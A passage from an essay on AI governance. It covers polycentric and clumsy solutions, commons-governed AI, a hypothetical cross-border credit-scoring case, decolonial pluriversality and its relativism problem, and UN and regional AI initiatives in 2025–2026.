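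The paper acknowledges that polycentric governance is not a cure-all, since coordination tends to get harder as the number of centres grows, and a polycentric system with bad rules can do worse than a centralised one.

### Clumsy solutions

In *The Case for Clumsiness* (2004), the political scientists Michael Thompson and Marco Verweij start from people's outlooks instead of their institutions. They draw on a theory they developed with the anthropologist Mary Douglas and others, which classifies social life by how much assigned roles ("grid") and commitment to a group ("group") each limit what a person may do. The two scales produce four outlooks, each with its own account of climate change. The last column of the table below extends the scheme to software that decides who gets a loan.

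| Outlook | Grid | Group | Response to climate change | Likely response to lending software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Low | High | Consume less and reduce inequality | Give borrowers control over lending |
| Hierarchical | High | High | Plan globally, on expert advice | License lenders and test their software |
| Individualist | Low | Low | Rely on markets and invention | Let lenders compete for customers |
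| Fatalist | High | Low | Nothing will help | Do not apply, and do not complain |

An "elegant" solution follows one outlook and excludes the others. Verweij, Douglas and colleagues (2006), in *Clumsy Solutions for a Complex World*, define clumsy solutions as policies that creatively combine all the opposing perspectives on a problem and how to solve it. Thompson and Verweij give three reasons to prefer clumsy solutions. First, each outlook captures something the others miss. Second, people whose views a government excludes will return as protesters or stop trusting it. Third, each way of organising fails on its own, since markets need someone to enforce contracts, and officials with no critics become corrupt or inflexible.

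A clumsy solution requires each side to hear the others and answer them, which rules out both an official monologue and a shouting match. Thompson and Verweij describe three ways to achieve this, one for each of the three active outlooks. Everyone can deliberate as equals, experts can listen and then combine the best arguments, or checks and balances can force rivals to respond to each other's criticism. They expect none of the three to be enough alone.

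This weakens the argument that wicked problems call for several institutions. One parliamentary committee that hears all sides could produce a clumsy solution. Ten agencies whose staff share the same hierarchical outlook would be polycentric but not clumsy. Having several institutions helps only if they bring in different outlooks or make it harder to ignore an outlook.

The theory's record on climate policy is mixed. Thompson and Verweij wrote in 2004 that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, had collapsed because Russia would not ratify it. Russia ratified it that November, and it took effect in February 2005. In *Clumsy solutions and climate change*, Verweij (2022) reviews seven predictions drawn from the theory, including one about the treaty's fate, and concludes that they have "stood the test of time". He is assessing his own work, but the prediction that renewable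 energy could become competitive has come true.

Fatalists pose the most serious difficulty for lending. Thompson and Verweij want nobody excluded, yet they tell only three stories about climate change because fatalists do not speak up. People who have given up on getting a loan may be the ones the software treats worst, so a regulator will have to seek them out. A decolonial critic would also ask who decided that there are four outlooks.

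### Two designs for AI

*A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017) was an early attempt to apply such ideas to AI. It identified three obstacles: developers know far more about their systems than regulators do, people disagree about what is desirable, and traditional lawmaking deals poorly with uncertainty. It concluded that state command alone would not work, and named polycentric governance among several sources of inspiration.

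Gasser and Almeida's model has three layers. The technical layer covers data and algorithms, with standards for qualities such as accuracy and auditability. The ethical layer sits above it and contains principles that apply to every kind of system. For instance, an insurer whose software charges people more because of their age or gender would violate the principle of equal treatment. The social and legal layer creates institutions, such as a body that certifies AI systems, and assigns responsibilities. Gasser and Almeida expected standards and principles to come before legislation, and suggested that a global committee could look after the shared principles.

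The layered model is based on computer networks, where engineers can change the cables without rewriting the software that runs over them. The layers of AI regulation are harder to separate. An accuracy standard for credit scoring or welfare software has to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful approvals, so engineers working in the technical layer make an ethical choice. If legislation comes years later, their choice may already be built into products. The model is useful as a checklist of the rules a system needs, but it does not specify which institution prevails when two layers conflict.

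*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) stays closer to Ostrom. Most writing on AI governance assumes that either companies or the state will be in control. Garrido-Merchán adds a third possibility, in which the communities that produce and depend on a resource govern it together. His taxonomy pairs each of five resources (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with each of Ostrom's eight features. Each of the 40 combinations describes one task that a community might perform for one resource.

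The clearest examples are data trusts and data cooperatives. In a data trust, a trustee manages pooled records and has a legal duty to the people the records describe. A data cooperative belongs to its members, as a credit union does. Unlike water in a canal, data does not run out as people use it, but Garrido-Merchán argues that the work of checking, documenting and hosting it can run short, so a community needs rules about who contributes.

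Garrido-Merchán's examples for computing power, which include public programmes in the United States and Europe that give researchers access to powerful machines, fit less well. By his own account, a commons differs from a company or a regulator chiefly because the people affected by the rules can change them, so a public programme whose users cannot do this is a state service. He acknowledges that computing power is a bottleneck and that some companies call their models open when they are not. Free-riding, or taking from the pool without contributing, is another risk. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's features to AI agents inside companies, a setting that resembles a village canal even less.

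### A credit-scoring app in three countries

Suppose a company in California offers small loans through a phone app in Kenya, Uganda and Zambia. It has a local lending subsidiary in each country, and all three buy their credit scores from the parent company. Five kinds of institution share the oversight:

- **A data protection authority** in each country checks which personal data the app collects and can order the lender to correct or delete them.
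- **A financial regulator** in each country licenses the lender and can demand its records.
- **A court** in each country can order disclosure, award compensation and overrule both authorities.
- **A regional body** runs a shared testing laboratory and passes warnings between governments, but cannot fine anyone.
- **A borrowers' association** in Kenya collects complaints from its members and can bring cases on their behalf.

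After a software update, the lending app starts treating everyone who uses the same phone as one customer. If a man fails to repay a loan, the score of the sister who shares his phone falls too. The Kenyan data protection authority has already approved the app, because customers agreed to let it identify their phones. The financial regulator sees nothing wrong either, since the overall refusal rate has not changed and fewer loans are going unpaid.

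The association notices that 120 of the 200 refusals its members report involve shared phones, although only about a fifth of the app's customers share one. Its members are not a representative sample, so this does not prove anything. But it gives the financial regulator a reason to demand the lender's full records, which show the same pattern. The data protection authority then finds that the lender has mixed up two people's data, which breaches its duty to keep records accurate. A court orders the lender to reconsider the refusals, and the regional body warns Uganda and Zambia, where the same version is running.

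Two competent authorities had missed the error, and a group with a different view of the problem found it. A single well-run regulator with its own complaints office might also have found it. Overlap helped because the association could make the regulator look again and the regulator had the power to obtain the records.

Suppose a Kenyan trader repays a loan, but the lender records it as unpaid. She moves to Uganda, applies to the parent company's subsidiary there and is refused. The Kenyan data protection authority gets the Kenyan lender to correct its record, but the parent company's scoring system still contains the error. The Ugandan authority considers this a Kenyan error, while the Kenyan authority says the refusal happened in Uganda. Uganda's financial regulator licenses lenders but has no power over a company that sells scores. In court, the Ugandan lender argues that it relied on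 the score in good faith, and the parent company's terms require any claim against it to be brought in California. The regional body deals only with governments, and the association has no members in Uganda.

Each institution has a defensible reason to decline the trader's case, so adding a sixth would not necessarily help her. Two rules would help. One would require the first authority to receive a complaint to keep it until another accepts it in writing, and the other would make each lender liable for the scores it buys. All three countries would have to agree on the first rule, so even a system with many centres needs some shared decisions.

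### Contradictory rules

Overlapping bodies may give conflicting orders. A data protection authority could tell the lender to delete old records that the financial regulator has told it to keep for a fraud investigation. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that this happens throughout AI policy because governments treat AI by analogy with products, platforms or infrastructure, each of which already has its own rules. The resulting rules for AI overlap and often contradict each other.

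A governance structure that works under one set of conditions may fail under another, as Australia's Great Barrier Reef shows. *The Fundamentals*, from the American environmental research centre SESYNC, describes work by Morrison and colleagues, who considered the reef's polycentric governance close to ideal around 2005. Since then the ocean has warmed, social norms have changed and the many decision-making bodies have struggled to keep up. The problems the researchers list include gridlock, incoherent policy and compliance failures. The case does not show that centralisation would have worked better, because a single reef authority could not have stopped the ocean warming either.

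The usual reply is that conflicts are tolerable if someone can settle them quickly. For example, a law could put the investigation first and require the lender's records to be deleted when it ends. This requires a court or joint committee that both authorities accept, which is usually possible within one country. Between countries, governments have to agree in advance whose decision will count.

### Choosing the friendliest forum

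A company facing several regulators may choose the weakest, a practice known as forum shopping. The lender could register in whichever of the three countries scrutinises applicants least, then demand that the other two accept its licence. Floridi points out in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that a multinational can look for the most lenient jurisdiction, while a community in the Global South subject to automated credit decisions cannot.

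Overlap also lets an association that one authority turns away try another, but the company has more lawyers and can keep trying for longer. A better reply is to apply each country's rules to everyone who lends to people there, wherever the lender is registered, much as the EU's AI Act covers products sold in Europe. The three countries could still recognise each other's tests if they agreed on a minimum standard.

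This works only if a country can shut out a lender that refuses to comply. Blocking an app is difficult, but a lender has to pay out loans and collect repayments, often through a mobile-money company that needs a local licence. The financial regulator could order that company to stop handling the lender's payments. A country that can't cut off payments this way would have to act with its neighbours, and a government that depends on the lender for jobs or tax may not want to act.

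### The cost to small administrations

Each additional body needs people to attend its meetings. Suppose six international bodies discuss AI, each meets four times a year, and each meeting takes one official a week, including preparation and travel. That comes to 24 weeks, about half of one person's working year. This is a small share of staff time in a large ministry, but about a quarter in a ministry with two officials working on AI. If small ministries stay away, the overlapping institutions will mostly reflect the views of countries that have enough staff to attend, and the third premise of the argument will fail.

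Small states could share the work. One official might represent several countries in a technical committee and report back through the regional body. That body could also run the testing laboratory, as neighbouring police departments share a crime laboratory. Ostrom's second feature, that costs should match benefits, would require richer members to pay more. The arrangement depends on trust, because the official from Kenya must be willing to raise Zambia's concerns even when Kenya's interests differ. Closing or merging some of the six bodies would save more time, and supporters of overlap should be willing to consider it. The third premise requires bodies that notice different errors, so two committees with the same members and mandate add cost but little benefit.

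### Plentiful but ineffective governance

Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, argues that AI governance already has too many institutions and declarations. He calls this "normative inflation", by analogy with printing money. Each new declaration of principles has less influence when nobody enforces the earlier ones. Companies learn that they can sign without changing much, while the public assumes that someone is in charge. The people most exposed to harm may be worse off than with no declaration, because the appearance of progress reduces the pressure for binding law.

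Floridi objects to non-binding rules that take the place of law, but not to those that lead towards it, as early data protection guidelines did in Europe. To tell them apart, he looks for a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding rule, duties for named actors and some form of monitoring. He judges that most prominent international declarations on AI have none of these.

He also rejects Ostrom's approach for AI. He argues that it works when participants have compatible goals, monitor each other and can impose graduated penalties, and that international AI governance lacks these conditions. The strongest states and companies can also shape the system itself, so many centres give them more ways to avoid control. This is a strong objection to relying on overlap among the United States, China and the largest developers. It is less convincing for the financial regulators of Kenya, Uganda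 and Zambia in the lending case, who could deal with each other regularly through the regional body and would all want to catch the same faulty lender.

The objection is mainly to institutions that cannot compel anyone to act. Floridi asks for a clear mandate, a way to combine different kinds of expertise, and credible consequences for breaking the rules. He allows that several regulators could meet these criteria together by recognising each other's decisions. In the lending case, the financial regulators and courts could impose credible consequences, but the regional body could not. Floridi's claim that more declarations make binding rules less likely also needs better evidence. He supports it largely with comparisons, such as research on people who stop responding to false alarms, and does not measure whether companies take AI declarations less seriously than before.

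One of Floridi's examples is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that averaged welfare claimants' yearly income to calculate debts many of them did not owe. He includes it among harms in countries that had adopted AI ethics principles, but Australia published its principles in November 2019, the same month the government stopped relying on income averaging alone. The scheme is better evidence about overlapping institutions. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, the rulings remained unpublished, and the scheme continued for more than two years until a case in the Federal Court. Australia had a second institution that identified the error, but its rulings bound the department only in the individual cases, and other claimants had no way to learn of them.

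## Pluriversality and the charge of relativism

Several institutions can correct each other's mistakes and still describe a problem in the same terms. Decolonial writers want a deeper variety, which they call pluriversality, where several ways of knowing and living coexist and none sets the terms for the rest. Critics reply that people who give up universal standards can no longer condemn anything, including a government that spies on its own minorities.

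### From Césaire to the Zapatistas

Mignolo defines pluriversality mainly by contrast with universality. In *Thinking and Engaging with the Decolonial*, his conversation with the Anishinaabe curator Wanda Nanibush, he rejects a non-European universality as well as a European one, so replacing Kant with Confucius as everyone's starting point would not be pluriversal. Western thought is part of the pluriversal, according to *Practices of Decoloniality* (2022), a review of a book by Mignolo and Catherine Walsh.

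Grosfoguel (2012), in *Decolonizing Western Uni-versalisms*, distinguishes two kinds of "abstract universalism": claims that are supposed to hold at all times and places, and the view from nowhere that he traces to Descartes. He thinks Western philosophers have often attacked the first kind while keeping the second. Marx, for example, tied ideas to the economy of their time but never asked whether European working men could stand for everyone. Grosfoguel argues that the Soviet Union then exported communism as a solution for all peoples, much as earlier empires had exported Christianity. He would object equally to a universal truth built only from Islamic sources.

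Grosfoguel draws his alternative from Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from Martinique who resigned from the French Communist Party in 1956. In his resignation letter, Césaire wrote that people can lose themselves by walling themselves off in the particular or by dissolving into the universal. He wanted "a universal rich with all that is particular". Grosfoguel takes this to mean that common principles should come from a dialogue between equals who keep their differences.

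Grosfoguel's example is the Zapatistas' "Other Campaign" in Mexico, which followed the Indigenous idea of "walking while asking questions". The Zapatistas planned to listen to oppressed groups across the country and build a programme from their demands, whereas a revolutionary party usually writes its programme first and then recruits people to it. Grosfoguel doesn't judge whether the campaign succeeded. The campaign did have a starting point, though, because its organisers had already decided that oppressed Mexicans were the people to ask.

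In *Toward a Decolonial Global Ethics*, Dunford separates two meanings of pluriversality that these examples combine. As a procedure, it means that people from different cultures work out values together through actual dialogue, not one a philosopher imagines. The dialogue need not end in consensus. As a value, pluriversality is the Zapatista ideal of a world in which many worlds fit. By this standard, a practice is acceptable only if it allows other ways of life to survive.

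### A land register drawn from satellite images

Suppose a government uses software to draw up a land register from satellite images. The software divides the country into plots, gives each plot one owner and marks any plot without crops or buildings as "unused". Herders graze cattle on some of the plots marked unused for three months a year, under an old arrangement with nearby farmers. The government relies on the register and leases those plots to a company.

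The government could respond by including more people, for example by hiring herders to label the images. The software would get better at recognising cattle tracks, but the herders would still have to choose between "used" and "unused". The government could also tolerate different values by declaring respect for the herding way of life while leaving the lease in place.

More institutions would not necessarily help either. The land ministry might check the boundaries, a data protection authority the owners' personal details, and an equality commission whether the software makes more errors in some regions than others. A court could overrule all three. This would be polycentric governance, but if all four bodies assume that land consists of plots with single owners, none of them will treat the missing grazing rights as an error.

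To make the register pluriversal, the government would have to let the herders help decide what the land map shows. The map might then include seasonal routes and shared rights alongside the farmers' plots. Somebody would still have to decide who gets the water in a drought. But the herders would have a recorded claim, which matters because governments have taken land before from people whose use of it they did not recognise as ownership. Dunford recounts how John Locke described common land in the Americas as "waste" because its inhabitants had not worked it in the way he thought created property. Colonists used that land as though it were empty.

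The newsletter Lo de Walter, drawing on Mignolo, distinguishes a multipolar order of states from pluriversality in knowledge, politics and ethics. Having several great powers would not make the world pluriversal. If Washington, Brussels and Beijing all promoted the same kind of land register, they would still be promoting a single idea of land.

### What the idea has meant for AI

The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos supplied much of the vocabulary for applying pluriversality to science and technology. In *Epistemologies of the South* (2014), he accepts modern science as valid but denies that it is the only valid knowledge. He wants people to judge each kind of knowledge by what it lets them do. One of his examples is rice farming in Bali, where water temples had long coordinated irrigation. Agricultural reformers replaced the temples' schedules with modern methods, harvests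 suffered, and a computer model later showed that the old schedules had worked well. The case supports Santos's view that useful knowledge can come from outside modern science. It also shows that people with different kinds of knowledge can share a test, since farmers, priests and engineers can all judge an irrigation schedule by the harvest.

Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, starts from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe's description of decolonisation as "disenclosure", the removal of barriers that colonial rule put up in land, body and mind. Race was one such barrier, because it fixed who counted as fully human. Mollema wants to abolish the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI creates or reinforces, such as biometric systems that restrict people's movement. Mbembe thinks people form their identities through relations with others, so he does not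 want cultures to isolate themselves.

Some barriers, however, protect people. Te Hiku Media refused to give its Maori recordings to outside companies. The herders might want to withhold a map of their wells from the company that leased their land. Disenclosure therefore requires a way to tell protective barriers from oppressive ones.

In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu (2026) apply pluriversality to the alignment of AI systems with human values. Developers often combine many people's preferences into one training target. Zhang and Lu object that this treats preferences as neutral facts, although inequality shapes both what people want and whose wishes developers record. Their "relational pluriversal alignment" would give more authority to people heavily exposed to AI's harms. It would look at their position in the system, such as their working conditions, instead of treating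 nationality or culture as a fixed profile. It would also rely on solidarity among people in different places who face similar risks. For example, a content moderator in Nairobi may have more in common with one in Manila than with a well-paid Kenyan software engineer.

Zhang and Lu offer this more as a critical lens than as a design. A developer who adopted it would still need a way to decide between two exposed groups that disagree. For instance, some speakers of a small language may want chatbots to learn it, while others fear that companies will profit from their recordings.

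*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) defines "ontological flattening" in AI systems as the conversion of a disputed, local meaning into a restricted technical category that people treat as neutral and find hard to contest. Classifying land as "unused" would be an example. Every AI system has to simplify, but simplification becomes flattening when it hides disagreement and the people affected cannot get the category revised.

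Mushkani illustrates this with three earlier studies of city spaces:

- **Generating images.** Thirty community organisations took part in a project that reduced 634 ideas about good public spaces to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants compared pairs of images 37,710 times, and researchers trained an image generator on the majority's choices. People preferred its images to the original model's more often than the reverse, but neutral answers remained common. A neutral answer might mean that both places looked equally good or that nobody can judge safety from a picture, and a choice between two images cannot record the difference.
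- **Rating streets.** Researchers trained a model on ratings of 60 locations and applied it to about 45,000 street images. Participants had linked inclusivity to acceptance and belonging as well as to access, but the model could shift it towards what a camera sees.
- **Testing models.** Twelve people described 100 urban scenes on 30 dimensions, and researchers compared seven AI models with their answers. On some dimensions people disagreed more than chance would predict, so there was no stable answer for a model to match.

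Mushkani also interviewed 11 experts, the first seven of them in law, ethics and AI, but reports only general themes and used them to refine the concepts. The interviews are not evidence of what residents want. The three studies are Mushkani's own, so they illustrate flattening without independently testing how common it is. The paper's distinction between pluralism in outcomes and pluralism in procedures is still useful. A chatbot could achieve pluralism in outcomes by describing the land dispute from the points of view of the company, the farmers and the herders, and still call the land unused. Pluralism in procedures would let the herders change that category.

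In Africa, the best-known proposal of this kind draws on Ubuntu, the relational view of personhood that Effoduh favours. Dunford notes that some cultures that hold this view treat the community, as well as the individual, as morally fundamental. Sabelo Mhlambi, who introduced many AI researchers to Ubuntu in a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center, argued that AI rests on a picture of people as separate, rational individuals. In his view, developers should ask how a system affects relationships.

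Ubuntu alone would not determine how to score a borrower. It could support counting her savings club as evidence that she is reliable, but it could also seem to support the lending app's error of lowering her score because her brother missed a payment. Ubuntu therefore needs interpreting, and the result depends heavily on who interprets it.

Pluriversality bears on epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, for example by giving their word too little credit. Putting Ubuntu in the preamble of an AI strategy does little to correct this. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, has done more, because its members helped produce knowledge instead of only supplying data. By 2020 they had built translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, though some had no formal training in the field. But good translation does not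 give their communities a say over what companies or ministries later do with it.

### Whether pluriversality can condemn anything

Relativism is the view that moral judgments hold only relative to a culture. If pluriversality implied relativism, forced marriage would be right wherever tradition approved of it. Some of Mignolo's statements can be read as relativist, because he describes decoloniality as one option among others. Dunford worries that this leaves no basis for criticism, since the participants in a dialogue open to every view might agree on something oppressive.

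Grosfoguel denies that "everything goes". He proposes a "negative universality", in which people share enemies but not solutions. He would seek dialogue with those who hold at least two of four positions: anti-patriarchal, anti-capitalist, anti-colonial and anti-imperialist. He would therefore choose Islamic feminists rather than al-Qaeda and, among the Aymara of Bolivia, Evo Morales rather than Víctor Hugo Cárdenas, the country's vice-president in the 1990s.

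Grosfoguel's rule does not reliably produce these choices. Al-Qaeda says it is fighting imperialism and foreign occupation, so it could claim two of the four positions while being violently patriarchal. A campaigner against forced marriage who likes free markets and has no opinion about empires would hold only one. Requiring all four would exclude al-Qaeda, but also most elected governments. Grosfoguel also draws up the list before the dialogue begins, although he criticises political parties for arriving with a finished programme.

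Dunford has a better test, under which a practice is wrong if it inevitably destroys other ways of life or depends on dominating others. This rules out slavery, and would rule out the lease if the herders had nowhere else to go. But the test applies to everyone, including people who never joined the dialogue, so it is a universal principle. Dunford replies that it differs from a colonial design because peasant, Indigenous and feminist movements developed it together, and because it leaves many ways of living open.

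The second part of that reply is stronger than the first, because a principle's origin, whether in dialogue or in Europe, does not make it right or wrong. The principle rests instead on the idea that people have a right to be different because they are equals, and many liberals would agree with that. Pluriversality can therefore escape relativism, but only by accepting at least one universal value. The remaining disagreement with liberals is about how people arrive at rules and how much those rules leave open.

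A further difficulty arises within communities. A village might leave its neighbours in peace and still forbid its daughters to attend school. Dunford wants to count sexist views as wrong, which works only if the daughters matter separately from the village's way of life. But Dunford declines to say in advance whether individuals, communities or nature are of fundamental moral importance, and this case requires an answer, at least about the daughters.

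### Fixed pictures of culture

Lehmann's complaint that decolonial writers treat cultures as closed and uniform applies to pluriversality too, since the image of "many worlds" suggests separate ones. Dunford explicitly rejects the idea that cultures have separate histories. Zhang and Lu warn that even well-meaning projects can reduce "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" to fixed sets of preferences. The theory can therefore accommodate the objection, but people who use it often still treat cultures as closed and uniform.

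Morgan Ndlovu describes such a case in Mignolo and Ndlovu-Gatsheni's *Decoloniality/Decolonization in the Twenty First Century* (2025), a special issue of a South African journal. Around 2012, scholars at the University of South Africa and nearby universities formed a decolonial research network, partly to help Black academics advance. Ndlovu, a member, recalls attempts to stop colleagues from writing about Soweto or Nelson Mandela because they were born elsewhere or belonged to another ethnic group. He blames these attempts on confusing decoloniality with nativism. The two are easy to confuse because anyone who believes that a person's position affects what they can know may conclude that only insiders should speak.

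Zhang and Lu's answer for AI is to group people by how a system affects them. This works well for content moderators but less well for the herders, who are more exposed to the register's errors than most people and also have a different understanding of what land is. A survey of everyone harmed by the register could record the herders' losses and miss that understanding.

### Governments that call scrutiny colonial

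The Indian philosopher of science Meera Nanda raised a more political objection in *Prophets Facing Backward* (2003). She argued that left-wing academics who treated modern science as merely Western had given Hindu nationalists respectable arguments for "Vedic science". In 2001, for example, India's University Grants Commission backed university courses in Vedic astrology. If science is just the West's local knowledge, asking for evidence that astrology works can look like a colonial demand.

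Santos could answer that astrology fails his own test, because it does not let people predict what it claims to predict. That answer is sound, but it depends on a test that astrologers do not control. Nanda also makes a stronger case that nationalists can use decolonial ideas than that they needed them, since Hindu nationalism is much older than the academic theories she criticises.

Mignolo's reply relies on his distinction between decoloniality and de-westernization, in which a government does not become decolonial by defying the West. In the special issue, he puts the Russian nationalist Dugin and J. Sai Deepak, an Indian lawyer who defends a Hindu civilisational identity, on the de-westernizing side. In an earlier interview, Critical Legal Thinking's *Delinking, Decoloniality, Dewesternization* (2012), he uses the BRICS countries as an example of de-westernization. In *Entrevista a Walter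 Mignolo* (2025), he places decolonial work in the public sphere, outside the state. On this account, a government cannot use the theory to silence its critics.

But Mignolo does not always keep to this. In the foreword to the special issue, Mignolo and Ndlovu-Gatsheni discuss the 2023 coups in Niger and Gabon. They hesitate to call the coups decolonisation, but write that calling a popular coup a threat to democracy supports the persistence of French coloniality. Soldiers in Niger had detained an elected president. A citizen of Niger could object to that without wanting to help France, but the foreword's argument would let the soldiers dismiss the objection as colonial.

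### Facial recognition and a minority that asks for limits

Suppose a government installs facial recognition cameras across its capital. The police use them to follow members of a religious minority to and from worship. The minority's organisations ask the government to ban live tracking in public and to require a court order before any search of stored images. The government replies that these limits come from the EU's AI Act and that local culture puts public safety before individual privacy. It cites a survey in which 70 percent of residents supported the cameras.

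The government has legal authority over the city, but by Mignolo's own distinction it does not speak for the culture. The survey may be accurate, but most respondents are not being followed. Zhang and Lu's approach would give particular weight to the minority because it is the group most exposed to harm. But the minority's leaders may not speak for all its members. Its shopkeepers might welcome cameras after a series of burglaries, while its young people want them removed. An inquiry would need to hear individuals as well as organisations.

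The resemblance to European law proves little. People can make a borrowed idea their own, as Táíwò argues, and sometimes they don't need to borrow. In 2022 S. Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, India, went to court to challenge the local police's use of facial recognition. Officers had stopped him in the street and photographed him. His case relied on the right to privacy in India's own constitution.

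Grosfoguel's rule gives a poor result here. The government could present itself as anti-colonial and anti-imperialist and qualify as a partner for dialogue, while a minority that only wants to worship in peace might meet none of the four conditions. Dunford's test does better, because tracking that makes people afraid to worship threatens their way of life, while a ban would leave the majority's intact because the police could still investigate crimes by other means. If the cameras only checked passports at an airport and singled out no group, the test would be much less decisive, and local opinion should count for more.

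Mushkani also sets limits on pluralism. A public-space model should not treat the presence of marginalised people as a sign of danger, whatever local officials believe. Anyone who excludes a view on such grounds should record what they excluded and why, name who decided, and allow an appeal. These duties would apply to a court that rejected the government's argument as well as to the police.

Dialogue requires some of the common minimum. People cannot discuss rules as equals if one side can identify the others on their way to the meeting and arrest them afterwards. Pluriversality needs protection for speech, assembly and belief before any dialogue starts. Individuals also need the right to disagree with their community or leave it, and a body independent of the government to hear complaints. Otherwise the strongest group in each place will decide what counts as the local culture.

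This minimum closely resembles parts of existing human rights law, including the rights to privacy and freedom of religion. A decolonial writer can accept the overlap and still insist that people in each country help decide how to apply those rights. Tracking worshippers because of their religion would be wrong in any city, but rules on how long a shop may keep camera footage could reasonably differ between Nairobi and Berlin.

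## The United Nations, regional bodies and summits measured against these demands

Governments that want to share some AI rules and set others themselves need a place to decide which rules to share. Since July 2026, the United Nations has run a forum on AI that every member state may join. It is one of several international initiatives from 2025 and 2026, none of which can compel a state or a company to do anything.

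| Initiative | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Reviews the research once a year without prescribing policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Any of the 193 member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Meets for up to two days a year |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 90 countries, including the United States and China | Sets out shared aims and relies on voluntary measures by industry |
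| World AI Cooperation Organisation, July 2026 | 29 founding countries, led by China | Promotes cooperation but makes no rules |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Secretary-general's call, November 2026 | All UN member states, if they respond | Asks for a framework on AI risks within a year |

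### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, adopted the text by consensus that August. It limits both bodies to non-military AI. The panel may have no more than two members of the same nationality, and one of its two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

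The consensus had broken down by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the 40 experts. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach". It lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Newsday reports that America's European allies, Russia and China all voted in favour. Southern governments can therefore help pass such a decision despite American opposition, but the vote gave them no power over American companies.

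*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), summarises the panel's first report. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The panel describes the divide between countries as a gap in the capacity to influence how AI develops as well as in access to AI. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

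Rittel and Webber would doubt that anyone can separate evidence from policy so cleanly. Cheap chatbots are a remedy if poorer countries lack access, but may make them more dependent if they lack influence. The panel's description of the divide therefore already makes some remedies look better than others. That description suits the Southern governments, which had been making the same argument.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states attended, but the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163. This is still a large change, since 118 countries had taken part in none of the seven earlier initiatives on the UN advisory body's chart. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of fewer than 50,000 people, will chair the second in New York on 3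 and 4 May 2027.

### Declarations and rival organisations

The New Delhi Declaration came from the fourth in a series of AI summits. According to Bot Populi, participants at the first, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, agreed that governments should presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe. Later summits did not take up the idea. The number of countries endorsing the main text rose from 29 to more than 90. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which commits it to little.

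China's World AI Cooperation Organisation is based in Shanghai. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, writes that Beijing is courting the South with training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global rules. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the organisation had few African members and no Western ones. They also suggested that China had built more capacity in other countries by releasing free-to-download models than through diplomacy. A ministry in Lusaka can download such a model without joining the organisation, so the organisation will need to offer something more, such as computing power.

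The United States leads a group of its own, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Its 24 signatories include Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, points out that groups like these choose their own members, so countries outside have no standing in them. Chile can offer lithium and Panama its ports, but a country with neither has to wait for an invitation. Governments with something to trade can choose among forums, much as companies do.

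The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is smaller than the UN resolution. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Named companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did make promises in it, whereas the UN resolution places no duties on companies.

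Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something firmer. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged member states to develop a framework within a year and back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

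The Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026) paraphrases Guterres as saying that there is no single model for dealing with AI risks and that countries need to be able to test whether systems work safely in local conditions. This fits Rittel and Webber's warning that local differences can outweigh similarities. But the framework he wants is still only a request, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it.

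### Regional bodies

*Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a study from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, gives a more hopeful account. It analyses 327 policy documents from the African Union, the G20, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. It concludes that these bodies are building a "third path" between the United States and China. Governments on this path cooperate on concrete problems, such as schooling or adapting to climate change, without choosing one technological bloc. They also help each other comply, which the study considers more effective than punishment where regulators are weak.

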